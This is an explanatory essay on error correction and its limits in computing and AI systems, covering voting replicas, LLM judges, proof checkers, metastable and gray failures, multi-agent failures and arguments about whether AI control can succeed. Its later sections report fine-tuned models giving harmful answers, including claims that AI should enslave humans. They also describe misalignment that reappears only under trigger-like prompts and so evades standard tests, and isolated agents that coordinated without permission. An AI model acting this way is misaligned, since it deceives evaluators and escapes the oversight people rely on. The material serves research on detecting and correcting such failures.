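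Some mistakes were shared even in the puzzle. If errors were independent, the first two votes should both have been wrong on no more than one or two of the million moves. This happened much more often when the software accepted long or badly formatted answers, and discarding those answers removed many of the shared mistakes.

### What do copies guarantee when they agree?

Copies on different machines also have to agree on which answer won the vote. A copy with a Byzantine fault can prevent this by sending different votes to different neighbours. Suppose three copies, A, B and C, have to agree on whether to pay an invoice. B receives a "pay" vote from A, and a message from C that A voted "don't pay". B cannot tell whether A sent two different votes or C misreported A's vote.

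Four replicas can reach agreement even if one is faulty. Around 1980, Marshall Pease, Robert Shostak and Leslie Lamport proved that if *f* replicas may be faulty and messages carry no unforgeable signatures, agreement requires at least 3*f* + 1 replicas. One common design uses 3*f* + 1 replicas and requires only 2*f* + 1 votes for each decision, because the *f* faulty replicas may never reply. Any two groups of 2*f* + 1 share at least *f* + 1 members. At least one of these is sound and won't vote for two conflicting decisions, so two such decisions can't both get enough votes. With four replicas, each decision needs three votes, and any two groups of three share at least two replicas.

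This guarantees that the sound replicas reach the same decision, but not that the decision is right. Under the theorem, a replica is faulty if it departs from its program. A replica whose model wrongly outputs "31 March" is still following its program, so four such replicas will agree on the wrong date even when the protocol works as designed. If we counted false answers as faults, all four replicas would be faulty, and the protocol can tolerate only one faulty replica in four.

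Replicas that work correctly may also give different answers because of rounding. Unless the software is deterministic, one replica has to produce an answer that the others accept or reject.

Using copies is harder when the agent takes actions. Three copies acting separately would send the accountant three emails, so they have to compare their proposals first and let only one copy act. Two drafts will rarely match word for word, so the software has to compare specific details, such as the total and the recipient. It may then miss a misleading sentence elsewhere in the email, and restoring a checkpoint can't undo the email once it is sent.

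### When is checking easier than answering?

Counting votes ignores whether there is good reason to believe an answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of legal questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model gave the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so they often outvoted the models that were right.

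A verifier that could recognise the right answer would close this gap. Some answers are much easier to check than to find. For example, finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051 takes a while, but confirming that 83 × 97 is correct takes only a moment. If a model solves such a problem in 30% of independent attempts, ten attempts will include a correct solution about 97% of the time, and it can be identified by multiplying. Sandberg says on the Future of Life Institute Podcast that choosing among parallel answers works if there is a good way to evaluate them.

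The answers an imperfect verifier accepts are less likely to be right on harder problems. Suppose a verifier accepts every right answer but also 5% of wrong ones, and the system keeps generating answers until the verifier accepts one. If the model is right 30% of the time, about 90% of the accepted answers will be right. If the model is right only 1% of the time, about 17% will be, because the same 5% error rate applies to many more wrong answers for each right one.

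Software tests are verifiers of this kind. The worst program in Knight and Leveson's experiment failed 9,656 times in a million, but a program with that failure rate has about a 14% chance of passing 200 random tests.

Developers often use another language model to judge open-ended answers, but the judge may make the same errors it is supposed to catch. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for marking other models. If the judge and the other model are both wrong on 15 of 100 questions and give the same wrong answer on 60% of those, the judge will mark nine wrong answers as correct. Judges gave too much credit to less accurate models, particularly those from the same company. They also gave too little credit to more accurate models, because they marked correct answers wrong whenever their own answers were wrong.

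Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, asked nine models to judge other models' written answers without an answer key. All nine gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after Goel and colleagues adjusted for accuracy. One judge, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, compared with 67% of those from Meta's Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, which have known answers, the Llama model got 51% right and Qwen2.5-7B got 41%. Goel and colleagues also found, as Kim and colleagues did, that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Newer judges are presumably more accurate, but greater accuracy doesn't by itself make their remaining errors independent of the errors of the models they judge.

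A panel of judges has the same weakness. Suppose each of five judges approves a bad answer 25% of the time. All five will approve it about 0.1% of the time if their errors are independent, but 25% of the time if they always err together. Li and Hai found that panels do better if the number of approvals required depends on how serious each kind of mistake is. Compared with a simple majority, this reduced errors, weighted by seriousness, by about 13%, or by about 16% when the rule also accounted for the measured correlations.

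*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* takes a different approach.

The 2026 paper argues that when errors are correlated, a system should examine the reasoning behind each answer instead of counting answers. This can help if the reasoning contains a visible mistake, but it won't help much if every step follows correctly from a false premise that the auditing model also treats as true.

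### Can a model correct its own work?

When a model reviews its own answer, the judge is especially similar to the model being judged. The model may also change right answers to wrong ones. If 90% of the first answers are right, there are nine right answers for every wrong one, so a review that spoils 1% of the right answers must correct 9% of the wrong ones to break even.

In 2023, Jie Huang and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could correct its own answers to school mathematics problems. The model got 95.5% right at first, 91.5% after reviewing its answers once and 89% after a second review. When the researchers used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising, its score rose to 97.5%. The model could fix some of its mistakes, but it was bad at identifying which answers were wrong. Developers have since trained models to check their steps while they work, so these scores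 are a poor guide to current models, though the break-even calculation still applies.

Outside evidence makes self-correction easier. If the assistant runs a program and gets an error message, or adds up the invoices in a spreadsheet and gets a different total, it has information that its first answer didn't include. Another sample from the same model usually adds much less information. In Li and Hai's experiment, a majority vote among three samples from one model reduced the average loss by only 0.001.

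Repairing a badly formatted answer may also hide a sign that it contains other mistakes. Meyerson and colleagues first used software that tried to fix such answers, but found that they were more likely to contain other mistakes. MAKER did better by discarding them and asking again, which was practical because each answer covered only one move.

### What does a proof checker guarantee?

Formal proof checkers exploit the fact that an answer can be easier to check than to find. A formal proof gives the theorem and every step in a precise language, and the checker tests whether each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Finding a proof may take years, but checking one is mechanical. It doesn't matter whether the proof came from a mathematician, a language model or a lucky guess. A model can therefore fail thousands of times and waste only computing time, provided the checker is sound.

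The model's false beliefs don't affect a proof checker, because it doesn't assess whether theorems are plausible. Its program can contain bugs, but designers keep the part that accepts or rejects steps small so that people can inspect it. A hardware fault could also make it accept a bad step, but anyone can run the check again on another machine. Sandberg suggests using proof checkers when an AI system gives an argument that people can't follow. He might not understand the economics, but he could at least confirm that the mathematics works.

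A checked proof shows only that a program satisfies the stated requirement, which may leave out something the developer wanted. Suppose a developer wants a program that sorts lists and asks for a proof that its output is always in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, because an empty list is in order. The statement should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input. The checker can't detect this omission, because it only tests whether the proof establishes the statement the developer wrote.

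Formal notation can also mean something other than what a reader expects. In Lean, a widely used proof checker, subtraction on the natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) never goes below zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0. A theorem that uses this subtraction may look like a familiar fact while stating something different. Contradictory assumptions are worse, since any conclusion follows from them. If a language model mistranslates the user's request into a formal statement, the resulting proof can be valid but prove something other than what the user intended.

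For the invoices, a developer could prove that a program returns the exact sum of the numbers in a column. The proof would cover every possible column, while testing could cover only some of them. To prove that the total is the one the user wanted, the developer would first have to define which invoices belong to last month and how to treat refunds, both of which depend on what the user means. Someone would also have to check that the spreadsheet matches the paper originals.

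## Can the whole system fail when every part works as designed?

A system can fail even if every program in it has been proved to meet its specification, because correct programs can disrupt one another. Engineers who run large online services have seen this in overloads that continue after their original cause is gone.

### An overload that outlasts its cause

Suppose a service can handle 1,000 requests a second and receives 800. If a client (the program making the request) gets no reply within two seconds, it sends the request once more. This rule is sensible because requests sometimes get lost.

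Now the service stops for ten seconds. Clients send 8,000 requests in that time and resend 6,400 of them after two seconds without a reply. When the service restarts, 14,400 requests are waiting. It needs 14.4 seconds to process them, so every new request also waits longer than two seconds, and its client resends it. This doubles the load to 1,600 requests a second, so the queue grows by 600 a second. The service runs at full speed, but its replies arrive after clients have stopped waiting for them. Without retries, only 8,000 requests would have been waiting, and the spare capacity of 200 a second would have cleared them in 40 seconds.

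Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues (2021) named this pattern in *Metastable failures in distributed systems*. In a metastable failure, a trigger such as the short outage overloads the system, and a sustaining effect such as the retries keeps it overloaded after the trigger is gone. The example service would always recover if it received fewer than 500 requests a second, because it could handle them even if every client sent its request twice. Between 500 and 1,000, it works normally but is vulnerable. Operators usually accept this risk, since staying below 500 would leave half the capacity idle. But once the overload begins, going back to 800 requests a second doesn't end it. The operators have to turn away more than three in eight of their usual requests until the queue clears.

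According to Bronson and colleagues, such failures can happen without any hardware failure, configuration error or software bug, and the root cause is often a feature that makes the system more efficient or reliable. Retries are one such feature. Another is a cache, which keeps recent answers so that a database doesn't have to look them up again. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) describes a database that can handle 300 requests a second. With a cache that answers 90% of requests, the service can accept 3,000. If the cache fails at that load, the database receives ten times as many requests as it can handle.

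Huang, Magnusson and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports and found 21 failures that seemed to be metastable, including at least four of the 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services in a decade. One failure at IBM lasted more than three days. Retries sustained over half of the failures. The reports often left out details, so the classification is partly a matter of judgement. About 45% of the triggers were engineers' mistakes or hidden bugs, so a part had often gone wrong at the start. But correcting the mistake doesn't end a metastable failure, and operators had to reduce the load in over half of the cases.

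On his engineering blog, Brooker (2021) recommends the paper by Bronson and colleagues but thinks it overstates its novelty, because people in control engineering, health care and operations research already knew about such problems.

Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, argue that overload is only a symptom of components destabilising one another as each tries to stabilise itself after a shock. In one of their cases, a large gaming platform used a program called a cluster manager to keep enough servers active. When a server failed to report in time, the manager put it to sleep and woke an idle one. Waking takes longer than going to sleep, so for a while fewer servers shared the work. Some of these became too overloaded to report, so the manager put them to sleep as well, and the number of active servers kept going up and down.

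The main change that Farahbakhsh and colleagues propose is for the manager to delay every sleep command until the replacement servers are awake. If waking takes 30 seconds and the manager checks for reports every 10 seconds, the delay has to be longer than 40 seconds. They prove that the new manager recovers from any temporary series of crashes, assuming that its messages arrive reliably. They also suggest handling original requests before retries. In the example above, the 8,000 original requests would then clear in 40 seconds, as if nobody had retried, and the operators wouldn't have to turn anyone away.

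The fault in these systems is in how the parts fit together, so engineers wouldn't find it by testing the client or the server separately. In *Analyzing Metastable Failures*, Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues (2025) model the whole service with queueing theory and simulation to predict when it is vulnerable.

### When the monitors disagree with the users

Operators can only reduce the load if they notice the problem. Huang, Guo and colleagues (2017), in *Gray Failure*, describe "gray failures" at Microsoft's cloud service Azure, in which a part keeps running but doesn't work properly. They argue that the key feature of a gray failure is that the system's failure detectors may detect no problem while users' programs are having problems. For instance, a monitor might send a server a tiny message every few seconds and always get a prompt reply, even though the server's disk is so slow that users'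 requests time out.

In one case at Azure, a storage server was running out of space, but a reporting bug prevented the program managing the storage from detecting this. The program kept sending data to the server, which crashed and restarted several times. Eventually the program took the server out of service, which is normally a sound repair. But the remaining servers then had to store more data, and some of them ran out of space and crashed in the same way.

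Extra equipment may not help either. Suppose a request needs replies from 100 servers, and each reply goes through one of 50 network switches, chosen at random. If one switch delays everything that passes through it, about 87% of requests will be slow (1 − 0.98^100), but a monitor that sends one message at a time will get a prompt reply 98% of the time. Li and Huang (2024), in a talk also called *Gray Failure*, point out that a cloud has plenty of spare resources for replacing failed parts, but they help only if someone detects the failure.

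A gray failure usually starts with a faulty part, but the monitor that misses it may be working exactly as designed, because its designers built it only to check whether the server replies. Similarly, in August 2025, Anthropic's evaluations failed to detect serving bugs that users had noticed.

### Are such accidents inevitable?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will eventually have serious accidents however carefully people run them. His main example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve stuck open, but a control-room light suggested it had closed, because the light showed only whether the signal to close had been sent. The operators misjudged how much water was in the reactor and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted.

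Perrow blamed system-wide accidents on two properties. A system is interactively complex if its parts can affect one another in ways nobody planned and operators can't easily see. It is tightly coupled if one event follows another too quickly for people to step in. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so people usually have time to deal with a problem in one department. A dam is tightly coupled, but its parts interact in simple ways. A nuclear plant has both properties. In such systems, Perrow held, small failures will sooner or later combine into an accident, and extra safety devices may make this more likely because they add parts that can interact.

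The main criticism came from researchers who studied "high-reliability organisations", such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control. These seemed to have both of Perrow's properties but had very few serious accidents, which the researchers attributed to training, overlapping checks and a habit of letting the person who knows most decide. Their record doesn't necessarily contradict Perrow, since an inevitable accident may still be rare, but this makes his theory hard to refute, particularly because he gave no precise way to measure complexity or coupling.

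Nancy Leveson, who ran the experiment with Knight on independently written programs, thinks both sides confuse safety with reliability. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), she treats accidents as the result of inadequate control. On her account, a system is safe if a controller (a person or a program) enforces the limits on its behaviour. The controller can do this only if it has accurate information about what it controls.

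One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. Investigators concluded that the most likely cause was a false signal from the sensors in the lander's legs. The jolt of the legs unfolding during the descent made the sensors signal a landing, so the software switched off the engines about 40 metres above the ground. Engineers knew that the sensors could give false signals, but the software's written requirements, which it met, didn't mention them.

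Critics of Leveson's method say that it takes a lot of expert work, that different analysts can get different results, and that it gives no probabilities to show which dangers to deal with first. Almost any accident can also be described afterwards as a lack of control, so accidents can't really test the theory. The method may still be useful for designing systems. Designers who applied it to the overloaded service would look at the client, which can't distinguish a lost request from a slow one. If the service could quickly reply "busy, try again in a minute", the client would have the information it needs.

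On Perrow's view, correcting parts one at a time helps by leaving fewer small failures to combine, but the correctors are also parts and may cause new interactions. The cluster manager, for example, was a corrector meant to replace failed servers. Perrow would add slack, such as longer delays before automatic reactions, or simplify the system. On Leveson's view, repairing parts may not fix the problem. If NASA had fitted identical new sensors and rechecked the software against the same requirements, the lander would have been just as likely to crash.

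### Where do teams of agents go wrong?

Developers increasingly combine several language-model agents with different roles, so that one might plan a program, a second write it and a third test it. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, studied seven such systems on more than 200 tasks. Six human annotators first read traces, the full records of what the agents wrote and did, without a fixed list of failures in mind. They grouped the failures they found, labelled some traces independently, and revised their definitions of the failures where they disagreed.

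They measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for lucky matches:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The human annotators reached a chance-corrected agreement score of 0.88. If they would have agreed on 80% of labels by chance, this score means they agreed on about 97.6%. Cemri and colleagues then had a language model label more traces. Its agreement with the human annotators was lower, at 0.77.

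The result is a list of 14 kinds of failure in three categories:

| Category | Share of failures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| System design and specification | About 44% | An agent repeats finished steps, or doesn't recognise when to stop |
| Misalignment between agents | About 32% | An agent withholds information or doesn't ask for clarification |
| Checking the result | About 24% | The agents stop too early, or check the result badly |

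In one trace, an agent had access to instructions to use a phone number as the login username. It didn't pass this on to the agent in charge, which tried the wrong username several times, never asked about it and gave up. In another, a checking agent confirmed that a chess program ran but not that it followed the rules of chess.

Cemri and colleagues then tried to improve ChatDev, a system whose agents play the roles in a software company. It succeeded on 25% of a set of 32 programming tasks. Clearer role descriptions raised this to 34.4%, and changing how the agents worked together raised it to 40.6%. The exact size of the gain, from eight tasks to 13, is uncertain because the set is small, and the system still failed on 19 tasks. On school mathematics problems, a better prompt raised a different system's score from about 85% to 90%.

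The gains came without any change to the underlying model, which supports the view of Cemri and colleagues, who cite Perrow and research on high-reliability organisations, that many of these failures come from how the system is organised. But it is debatable whether every agent worked as designed. An employee who kept the username to himself would have made a mistake, and a more capable model might have mentioned it. There is no specification for when a language model must pass on information or ask a question, so the same trace could be classed as a fault in one agent or in how the system is organised.

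*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) allows a failure to have more than one label, because several causes may interact. It covers only discussions that ended in a wrong answer. If the same lapses are also common in discussions that reach the right answer, removing them might not help much.

Agents may also work together when nobody wants them to. In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that agents meant to be isolated from one another had communicated and coordinated without permission.

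### Correct training with an unwanted result

A single model can also go wrong even though every calculation in its training is correct. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), Betley, Warncke and colleagues describe fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on examples in which an assistant responds to programming requests with insecure code and doesn't warn the user. The model learned to write insecure code, but it also began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. It sometimes claimed that AI should enslave humans. The researchers, who first reported this effect in 2025, call it emergent misalignment.

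On eight selected questions, about 20% of the answers were misaligned, while none of the original model's were. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) note in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the researchers picked these questions after seeing the answers, because they found the answers interesting. On 48 questions chosen in advance, about 6% of the answers were misaligned.

The training met its specification, which was to make the answers in the examples more likely. A reference run on trusted hardware would produce the same model. Training on code in general doesn't explain the effect, since models fine-tuned on secure code didn't show it.

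Replications have had mixed results. Schreiber and Goldstein found the effect again in GPT-4o, but only two of 12 open models showed it with both random seeds they tried. Three more showed it with one seed. The two consistent models both had more than 200 billion weights. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), training on insecure code made all four models tested less aligned, including two open models that also had more than 200 billion weights. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a study by Dickson that found rates well under 1% in open models, but those had at most 32 billion weights. These results would be consistent with each other if the effect depended on model size.

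It is hard to be sure, because the studies measured misalignment differently. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that the measured rate depends on the questions, the judge and the score that counts as misaligned. They tested eight models on 13 sets of training data and found that models with similar overall rates could misbehave in very different ways.

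Schreiber and Goldstein argue that developers can avoid the effect by stopping fine-tuning earlier. They saved checkpoints during fine-tuning and tested whether each one was significantly less aligned than a model trained on secure code. One version of DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the skill after eight of 40 steps, without a statistically significant loss of alignment. Seven training runs showed the effect, and in five of them a checkpoint with at least 90% of the skill passed the test. In the other two, the developer would have to give up 13% and 25% of the skill to pass. A model that passes may still be affected, since rare misbehaviour might not show up in the 720 answers they collected from each model.

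The obvious correction is to train the model further on good examples. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) did this with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, using up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. The models could then pass the usual tests, but some answers were misaligned again when a prompt resembled the original training, for instance by asking for the answer as a Python string (text formatted as code).

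Mixing good and bad examples from the start had a similar effect. When 20% of the examples were insecure code and the rest were good conversations, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When it had to use the Python format, 22.3% of its answers were misaligned. The figure for GPT-4.1 was 31.2%.

In another experiment, 20% of the training examples were recipes for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were safe recipes without fish. After this training, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to a user bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. If one request in 1,000 mentioned fishing and the model misbehaved at the same rate on those requests, about one answer in 11,500 would be misaligned. A random sample of 1,000 answers would then have only about an 8% chance of including at least one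 misaligned answer.

### What could a corrector compare?

In the overloaded service, a corrector could detect the problem within seconds by comparing the number of requests that arrive with the number of clients that get an answer in time. Restarting the service with an empty queue would return it to an earlier, working state and end the overload. But the service would be just as vulnerable as before, because the old software includes the retry rule.

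In a gray failure, an operator who compares the monitors' reports with how users' programs are running can at least see that the two don't match, even before anyone knows which part is responsible. Restoring a checkpoint won't help if the slow disk or switch is still in use.

A team of agents is harder to check, because a second run would probably produce a different conversation even if nothing had gone wrong. Following the end-to-end argument, a corrector could compare the finished work with the user's request. This would expose a chess program that allows illegal moves. But if the request was vague, the corrector has nothing definite to compare the work with. Restarting the agents from an earlier point in the conversation may only repeat the problem if their roles are badly defined.

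With emergent misalignment, a corrector could compare the fine-tuned model with the original. But fine-tuning is supposed to change the model, so someone has to decide which differences are unintended. Restoring the original weights would remove both the misalignment and the new skill. A checkpoint from partway through training may have most of the skill without the misalignment, but to find it, the developer would have to test how checkpoints answer questions unrelated to the task.

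## Could any error-correction scheme cover every possible malfunction?

A developer who tests a fine-tuned model for unwanted changes can only test for changes that come to mind. This seems to mean that no scheme could protect against malfunctions nobody has thought of. But "covering every malfunction" can mean at least three things:

- Engineers can list every way in which the system might malfunction.
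- People or machines detect every malfunction when it happens.
- The total chance of a serious failure, whatever its cause, stays below a stated limit.

Keeping the total chance of failure below a limit doesn't require a complete list of possible malfunctions. Suppose the assistant that handles invoices can also pay them, but only from an account that holds £500 and has no overdraft. The company can't lose more than £500 from that account, whether the cause is a faulty chip, a software bug, a false belief or something nobody has imagined. This guarantee depends on the bank's software, which is much easier to check than the assistant.

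Comparing a system's output with that of a reference run on trusted equipment reveals any difference, whatever its cause, so engineers can detect a malfunction they haven't listed in advance. Listing a malfunction doesn't guarantee that they will detect it. For example, engineers know that a compiler bug can affect every replica in the same way, but they can't find such a bug by comparing the replicas.

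### How long would the list be?

Take a machine with 10,000 parts, each of which can go wrong in ten ways. It has 100,000 possible single faults. If *k* different parts are faulty at once, the number of possibilities is:

combinations = (ways to choose k parts out of 10,000) × 10^k

| Faults at once | Combinations | Time to test them all at 1,000 per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 100 seconds |
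| 2 | About 5 billion | 58 days |
| 3 | About 167 trillion | 5,300 years |

A real cluster has far more than 10,000 parts, and the count includes only the ten faults that engineers thought of.

Most of these combinations are very unlikely. If each part has a one-in-a-million chance of becoming faulty during a job, independently of the others, the chance of two or more faults is about one in 20,000, and the chance of three or more is about one in six million. Engineers who have shown that the machine survives every single fault and every pair can therefore leave the triples untested, because even if every triple were disastrous, the added risk would be no greater than that one in six million. But this reasoning fails if one cause, such as a bad production batch, can damage three parts together.

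Engineers also shorten the list by grouping faults that have the same effect. An AND gate, for example, has two input wires and one output wire, and each could be stuck at 0 or at 1, which makes six faults. If any of the three wires is stuck at 0, the gate always outputs 0, so those three faults form one group. That leaves four groups, and three tests expose all of them (setting the inputs to 1 and 1, then 0 and 1, then 1 and 0). If the machine's 100,000 faults fell into 200 groups, there would be only about 1.35 million kinds of triple, which would take 23 minutes to test.

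Grouping faults works only if all the faults in a group have the same effect in every situation that matters, including in combination with other faults, and this can easily be false. Suppose three copies of a program vote on an answer. A fault in copy A and a fault in copy B seem equivalent, because the other two copies outvote either one. But if copy A already has a fault, another fault in A is harmless, while a fault in B can produce a wrong majority. Similarly, two flipped bits that change two weights by the same amount can have different effects if one of the weights is a super weight.

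An error-correction scheme doesn't need a list of every possible malfunction if it groups them coarsely enough. Protocols that tolerate Byzantine faults, for example, treat everything a faulty replica might do as one group, including things nobody foresaw. Their guarantee still depends on how many replicas are faulty, so an unforeseen problem that affects too many at once could prevent the replicas from agreeing.

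### Does every layer bring its own kind of error?

Ellen and Landry argue that detection can never be complete, and that this makes disaster inevitable in the long run. They are mainly concerned with future AI that maintains and changes itself without human help, but the part of their argument about error correction applies more widely. As Ellen summarises it, that part has four premises.

One premise is that each new layer of a system brings new kinds of error. Copies can repair flipped bits and checksums can reveal garbled packets, but neither helps against a malicious program on the server. A virus scanner, in turn, doesn't help against an attacker who has trained a hidden behaviour into a neural network. Ellen concludes that knowing how to correct errors at one layer is little help in correcting errors at the next.

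The protections used in AI clusters support this premise, since each one misses errors that arise at other layers. But a new kind of error doesn't always need a new corrector, because one check on the final result can cover many layers below it (the end-to-end argument). This requires a correct result to compare with.

Ellen's next premise is that there is often no single standard for what counts as an error, because the meaning of "error" becomes more ambiguous at higher layers. This is hard to deny, since whether the answer "31 March" was an error depended on which of five reasonable standards was applied.

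However, to limit serious failures, engineers only have to define the serious ones, and the definition can be broad enough to include some harmless actions. For example, a company could require a person to approve every payment to a new account. This would block some harmless payments, but nobody would have to define exactly which payments are errors. The approach works for actions that people can recognise as risky before they happen. It works less well for harm that accumulates from many small effects, like pollution, which is the kind that worries Ellen and Landry most. Ellen's premise is much stronger for this kind of harm, because each effect may be harmless by itself and a rule broad enough to catch them all might forbid nearly everything the system does.

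### Does a monitor have to be bigger than what it monitors?

Ellen also argues that it takes many components to work out the effects of a single one. These components have effects of their own, and monitoring those effects takes still more components. Ellen therefore considers it inconsistent to claim that a system can detect all the side effects of its own parts.

Ellen thinks making the system more capable doesn't help, because the number of possible interactions grows faster than the number of components. A system with 1,000 components has 499,500 pairs that could interact, and one with 2,000 has almost 2 million. The number of larger groups grows even faster, roughly doubling with each new component.

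Monitors usually check one property of a result, which can take far less computation than producing the result. Column checks on matrix products, packet checksums and proof checkers all work this way. The premise that a monitor needs at least as much computation as the system it checks is therefore false as a general claim. The argument based on it would be decisive if a monitor had to predict every effect of every component.

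These checks ignore everything except the property they test, as Ellen could point out. A checksum doesn't measure the heat a chip gives off or how an email affects its reader. But this objection changes the question from whether monitoring is possible to whether the ignored effects matter.

Restoring an earlier state requires even less knowledge than monitoring. When operators restore a model's weights from a checkpoint, they overwrite every weight with its saved value, so it doesn't matter whether radiation, a buggy optimizer or an unknown cause changed the weights. The operators need a sound copy and a working way to restore it, but they don't need to know everything that could disturb the weights. If a company restarts its assistant from a clean copy every night, no corruption inside the assistant can build up for longer than a day, even if nobody notices it.

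A reset can't recall emails already sent or repair the faulty chip that corrupted the weights. Ellen also asks whether backups work when a system keeps learning, because restoring the old state deletes what it has learned since. That loss is often acceptable for today's assistants, because their weights usually stay fixed between updates. It is a much bigger problem for AI that is supposed to rewrite itself.

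Landry makes a similar argument about control in the discussion of *What if alignment is not enough*, an essay in which Will Petillo summarises the pair's case. The more powerful an AI is, Landry says, the more powerful its control system must be, and that adds complexity and potential for harm. Petillo expresses the dilemma as a formula:

y = x^a − x^b

Here *x* is the AI's capability and *y* is its effect on the world, where positive numbers are good. The exponent *a* describes how fast the power to control the system grows with capability, and *b* describes how fast the part that needs controlling grows. If *a* is 1 and *b* is 2, an AI with capability 0.5 has an effect of 0.25, but one with capability 10 has an effect of −90. If the exponents are swapped, the effect at capability 10 is +90.

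The formula makes the disagreement clear but doesn't help settle it, because nobody has measured *a* or *b*. Petillo says the claim that *b* is larger depends on control-theory mathematics he couldn't fully follow. Column checks and checksums suggest that *b* isn't larger for every task, but they don't show whether it is larger for an AI that acts on the whole world.

### Can a correction arrive in time?

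The remaining premise is that correction lags behind effects. A monitor needs time to measure what a component has done and compare it with a standard. Ellen argues that the effects may have spread in the meantime beyond what the monitor can detect or repair.

Petillo adds that small errors don't always cancel out. Engineers can predict the pressure of a gas because the random movements of its atoms average out. But when three bodies orbit one another, a tiny error in measuring their positions can grow exponentially until the prediction is useless. Errors might grow in the same way if an AI tried to predict its effects on the world.

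A corrector that keeps measuring doesn't need to predict so far ahead. Suppose an error doubles between one correction and the next, each correction removes 60% of it, and a new disturbance then adds one unit:

new error = 2 × 0.4 × old error + 1

Suppose an error doubles between corrections, each correction removes 60% of it, and one unit of new error is then added. The error after each cycle is 0.8 × old error + 1, which settles at five units. If each correction removes only 40%, the formula becomes 1.2 × old error + 1, and the error grows without limit. So correction can control an error that grows exponentially, but in this example only if it removes more than half of the error each time. If the corrector acts half as often, the error quadruples between corrections, and each correction has to remove more than 75%.

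Engineers can also hold back an effect until they have checked it. The assistant's email can stay in a drafts folder while a second program compares the total with the invoices, and a developer can try a new version on a few users before releasing it to everyone. One objection is that an AI couldn't stop all its parts to inspect them, since the inspector is one of the parts, but the inspector could run on separate hardware. Ellen objects that some effects of a new component appear only when it runs with everything else. This is harder to answer, because a trial reveals only the effects that occur during it.

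These four premises therefore show that correction is weakest against effects that are hard to define, spread quickly and can't be undone, not that it must fail.

### Does an incomplete list make failure inevitable?

One practical example in the discussion of Petillo's essay is the door panel that came off a Boeing 737 Max 9 in flight in January 2024. The bolts that should have held it were missing. Boeing and its regulator had procedures to prevent such mistakes, and had tightened their controls after two earlier crashes of Max aircraft. Defenders of Ellen and Landry's argument say that control fails wherever people forget to look, and that nobody can ever be sure that they have considered everything relevant.

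The example shows that Boeing's controls didn't catch every malfunction. But well under one airline flight in a million ends in a fatal accident, even though no airline has a complete list of what can go wrong. The commenter accepts that control works "for most kinds of problems, most of the time", but objects that it won't work in every circumstance, every time. That objection is about whether controls catch every malfunction, not about the total risk.

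Aviation is a limited guide, however, because its low accident rate comes from decades of investigating crashes and correcting their causes. If a single failure of an AI system could be catastrophic for everyone, no one would have the opportunity to learn from it.

The commenter Dakara suggests that a very capable AI could protect itself with 100 layers of defence, so that if one malfunctioned, the other 99 would report it. If each layer independently missed 10% of problems, the probability of a problem getting past all 100 would be 10^−100. But if one problem in 10,000 got through because of a weakness that all the layers shared, the probability would be at least one in 10,000. Dakara also suggests making the monitors different from one another and having them vote on repairs. This would help, but independently written programs still share some mistakes.

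A commenter on *The control problem unsolved or unsolvable* argues that such considerations show at most that the problem is unsolvable in practice, not that a solution is logically impossible. The commenter suggests that enough robustness might make failures so rare that nobody would expect one even over geological time. Ellen replies that if the problem is unsolvable in practice, that is reason enough to restrict AI development. That may be right, but the dispute is then about failure rates and practical tradeoffs, which a purely logical argument can't settle.

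### What does Rice's theorem rule out?

Landry offers a logical argument based on Rice's theorem, which Henry Rice published in 1953. The theorem is that no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether that program's behaviour has a given property. The only exceptions are trivial properties, which all programs have or none do.

No checker can tell, for every program, whether it ever orders a payment. If one existed, we could take any program P that never orders a payment and write a new program that runs P and then orders one. The new program would order a payment exactly when P finishes, so the checker would tell us whether P finishes. Alan Turing's work in 1936 implies that no program can do this for every such P.

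The theorem is about a checker that must correctly answer yes or no for every program. In their survey of impossibility theorems that apply to AI, Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) define such theorems as showing that a problem can't be solved as described. If engineers change that description, the theorem may no longer apply.

Engineers can design a checker that approves a program only if it finds a proof that the program is safe. It rejects all others, including any whose safety it can't determine. Such a checker will reject some safe programs, but it never approves an unsafe one. Many programming languages already have checkers like this, which reject any program that might, for example, use a piece of text as a number.

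Engineers can also write the program so that they can prove it correct. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues published such a proof for seL4, the core of an operating system. They used some 200,000 lines of proof to show that about 8,700 lines of code met their specification. They assumed that the hardware worked and that the compiler translated the code correctly. Rice's theorem allows such proofs, but it means that no automatic method will find one for every correct program.

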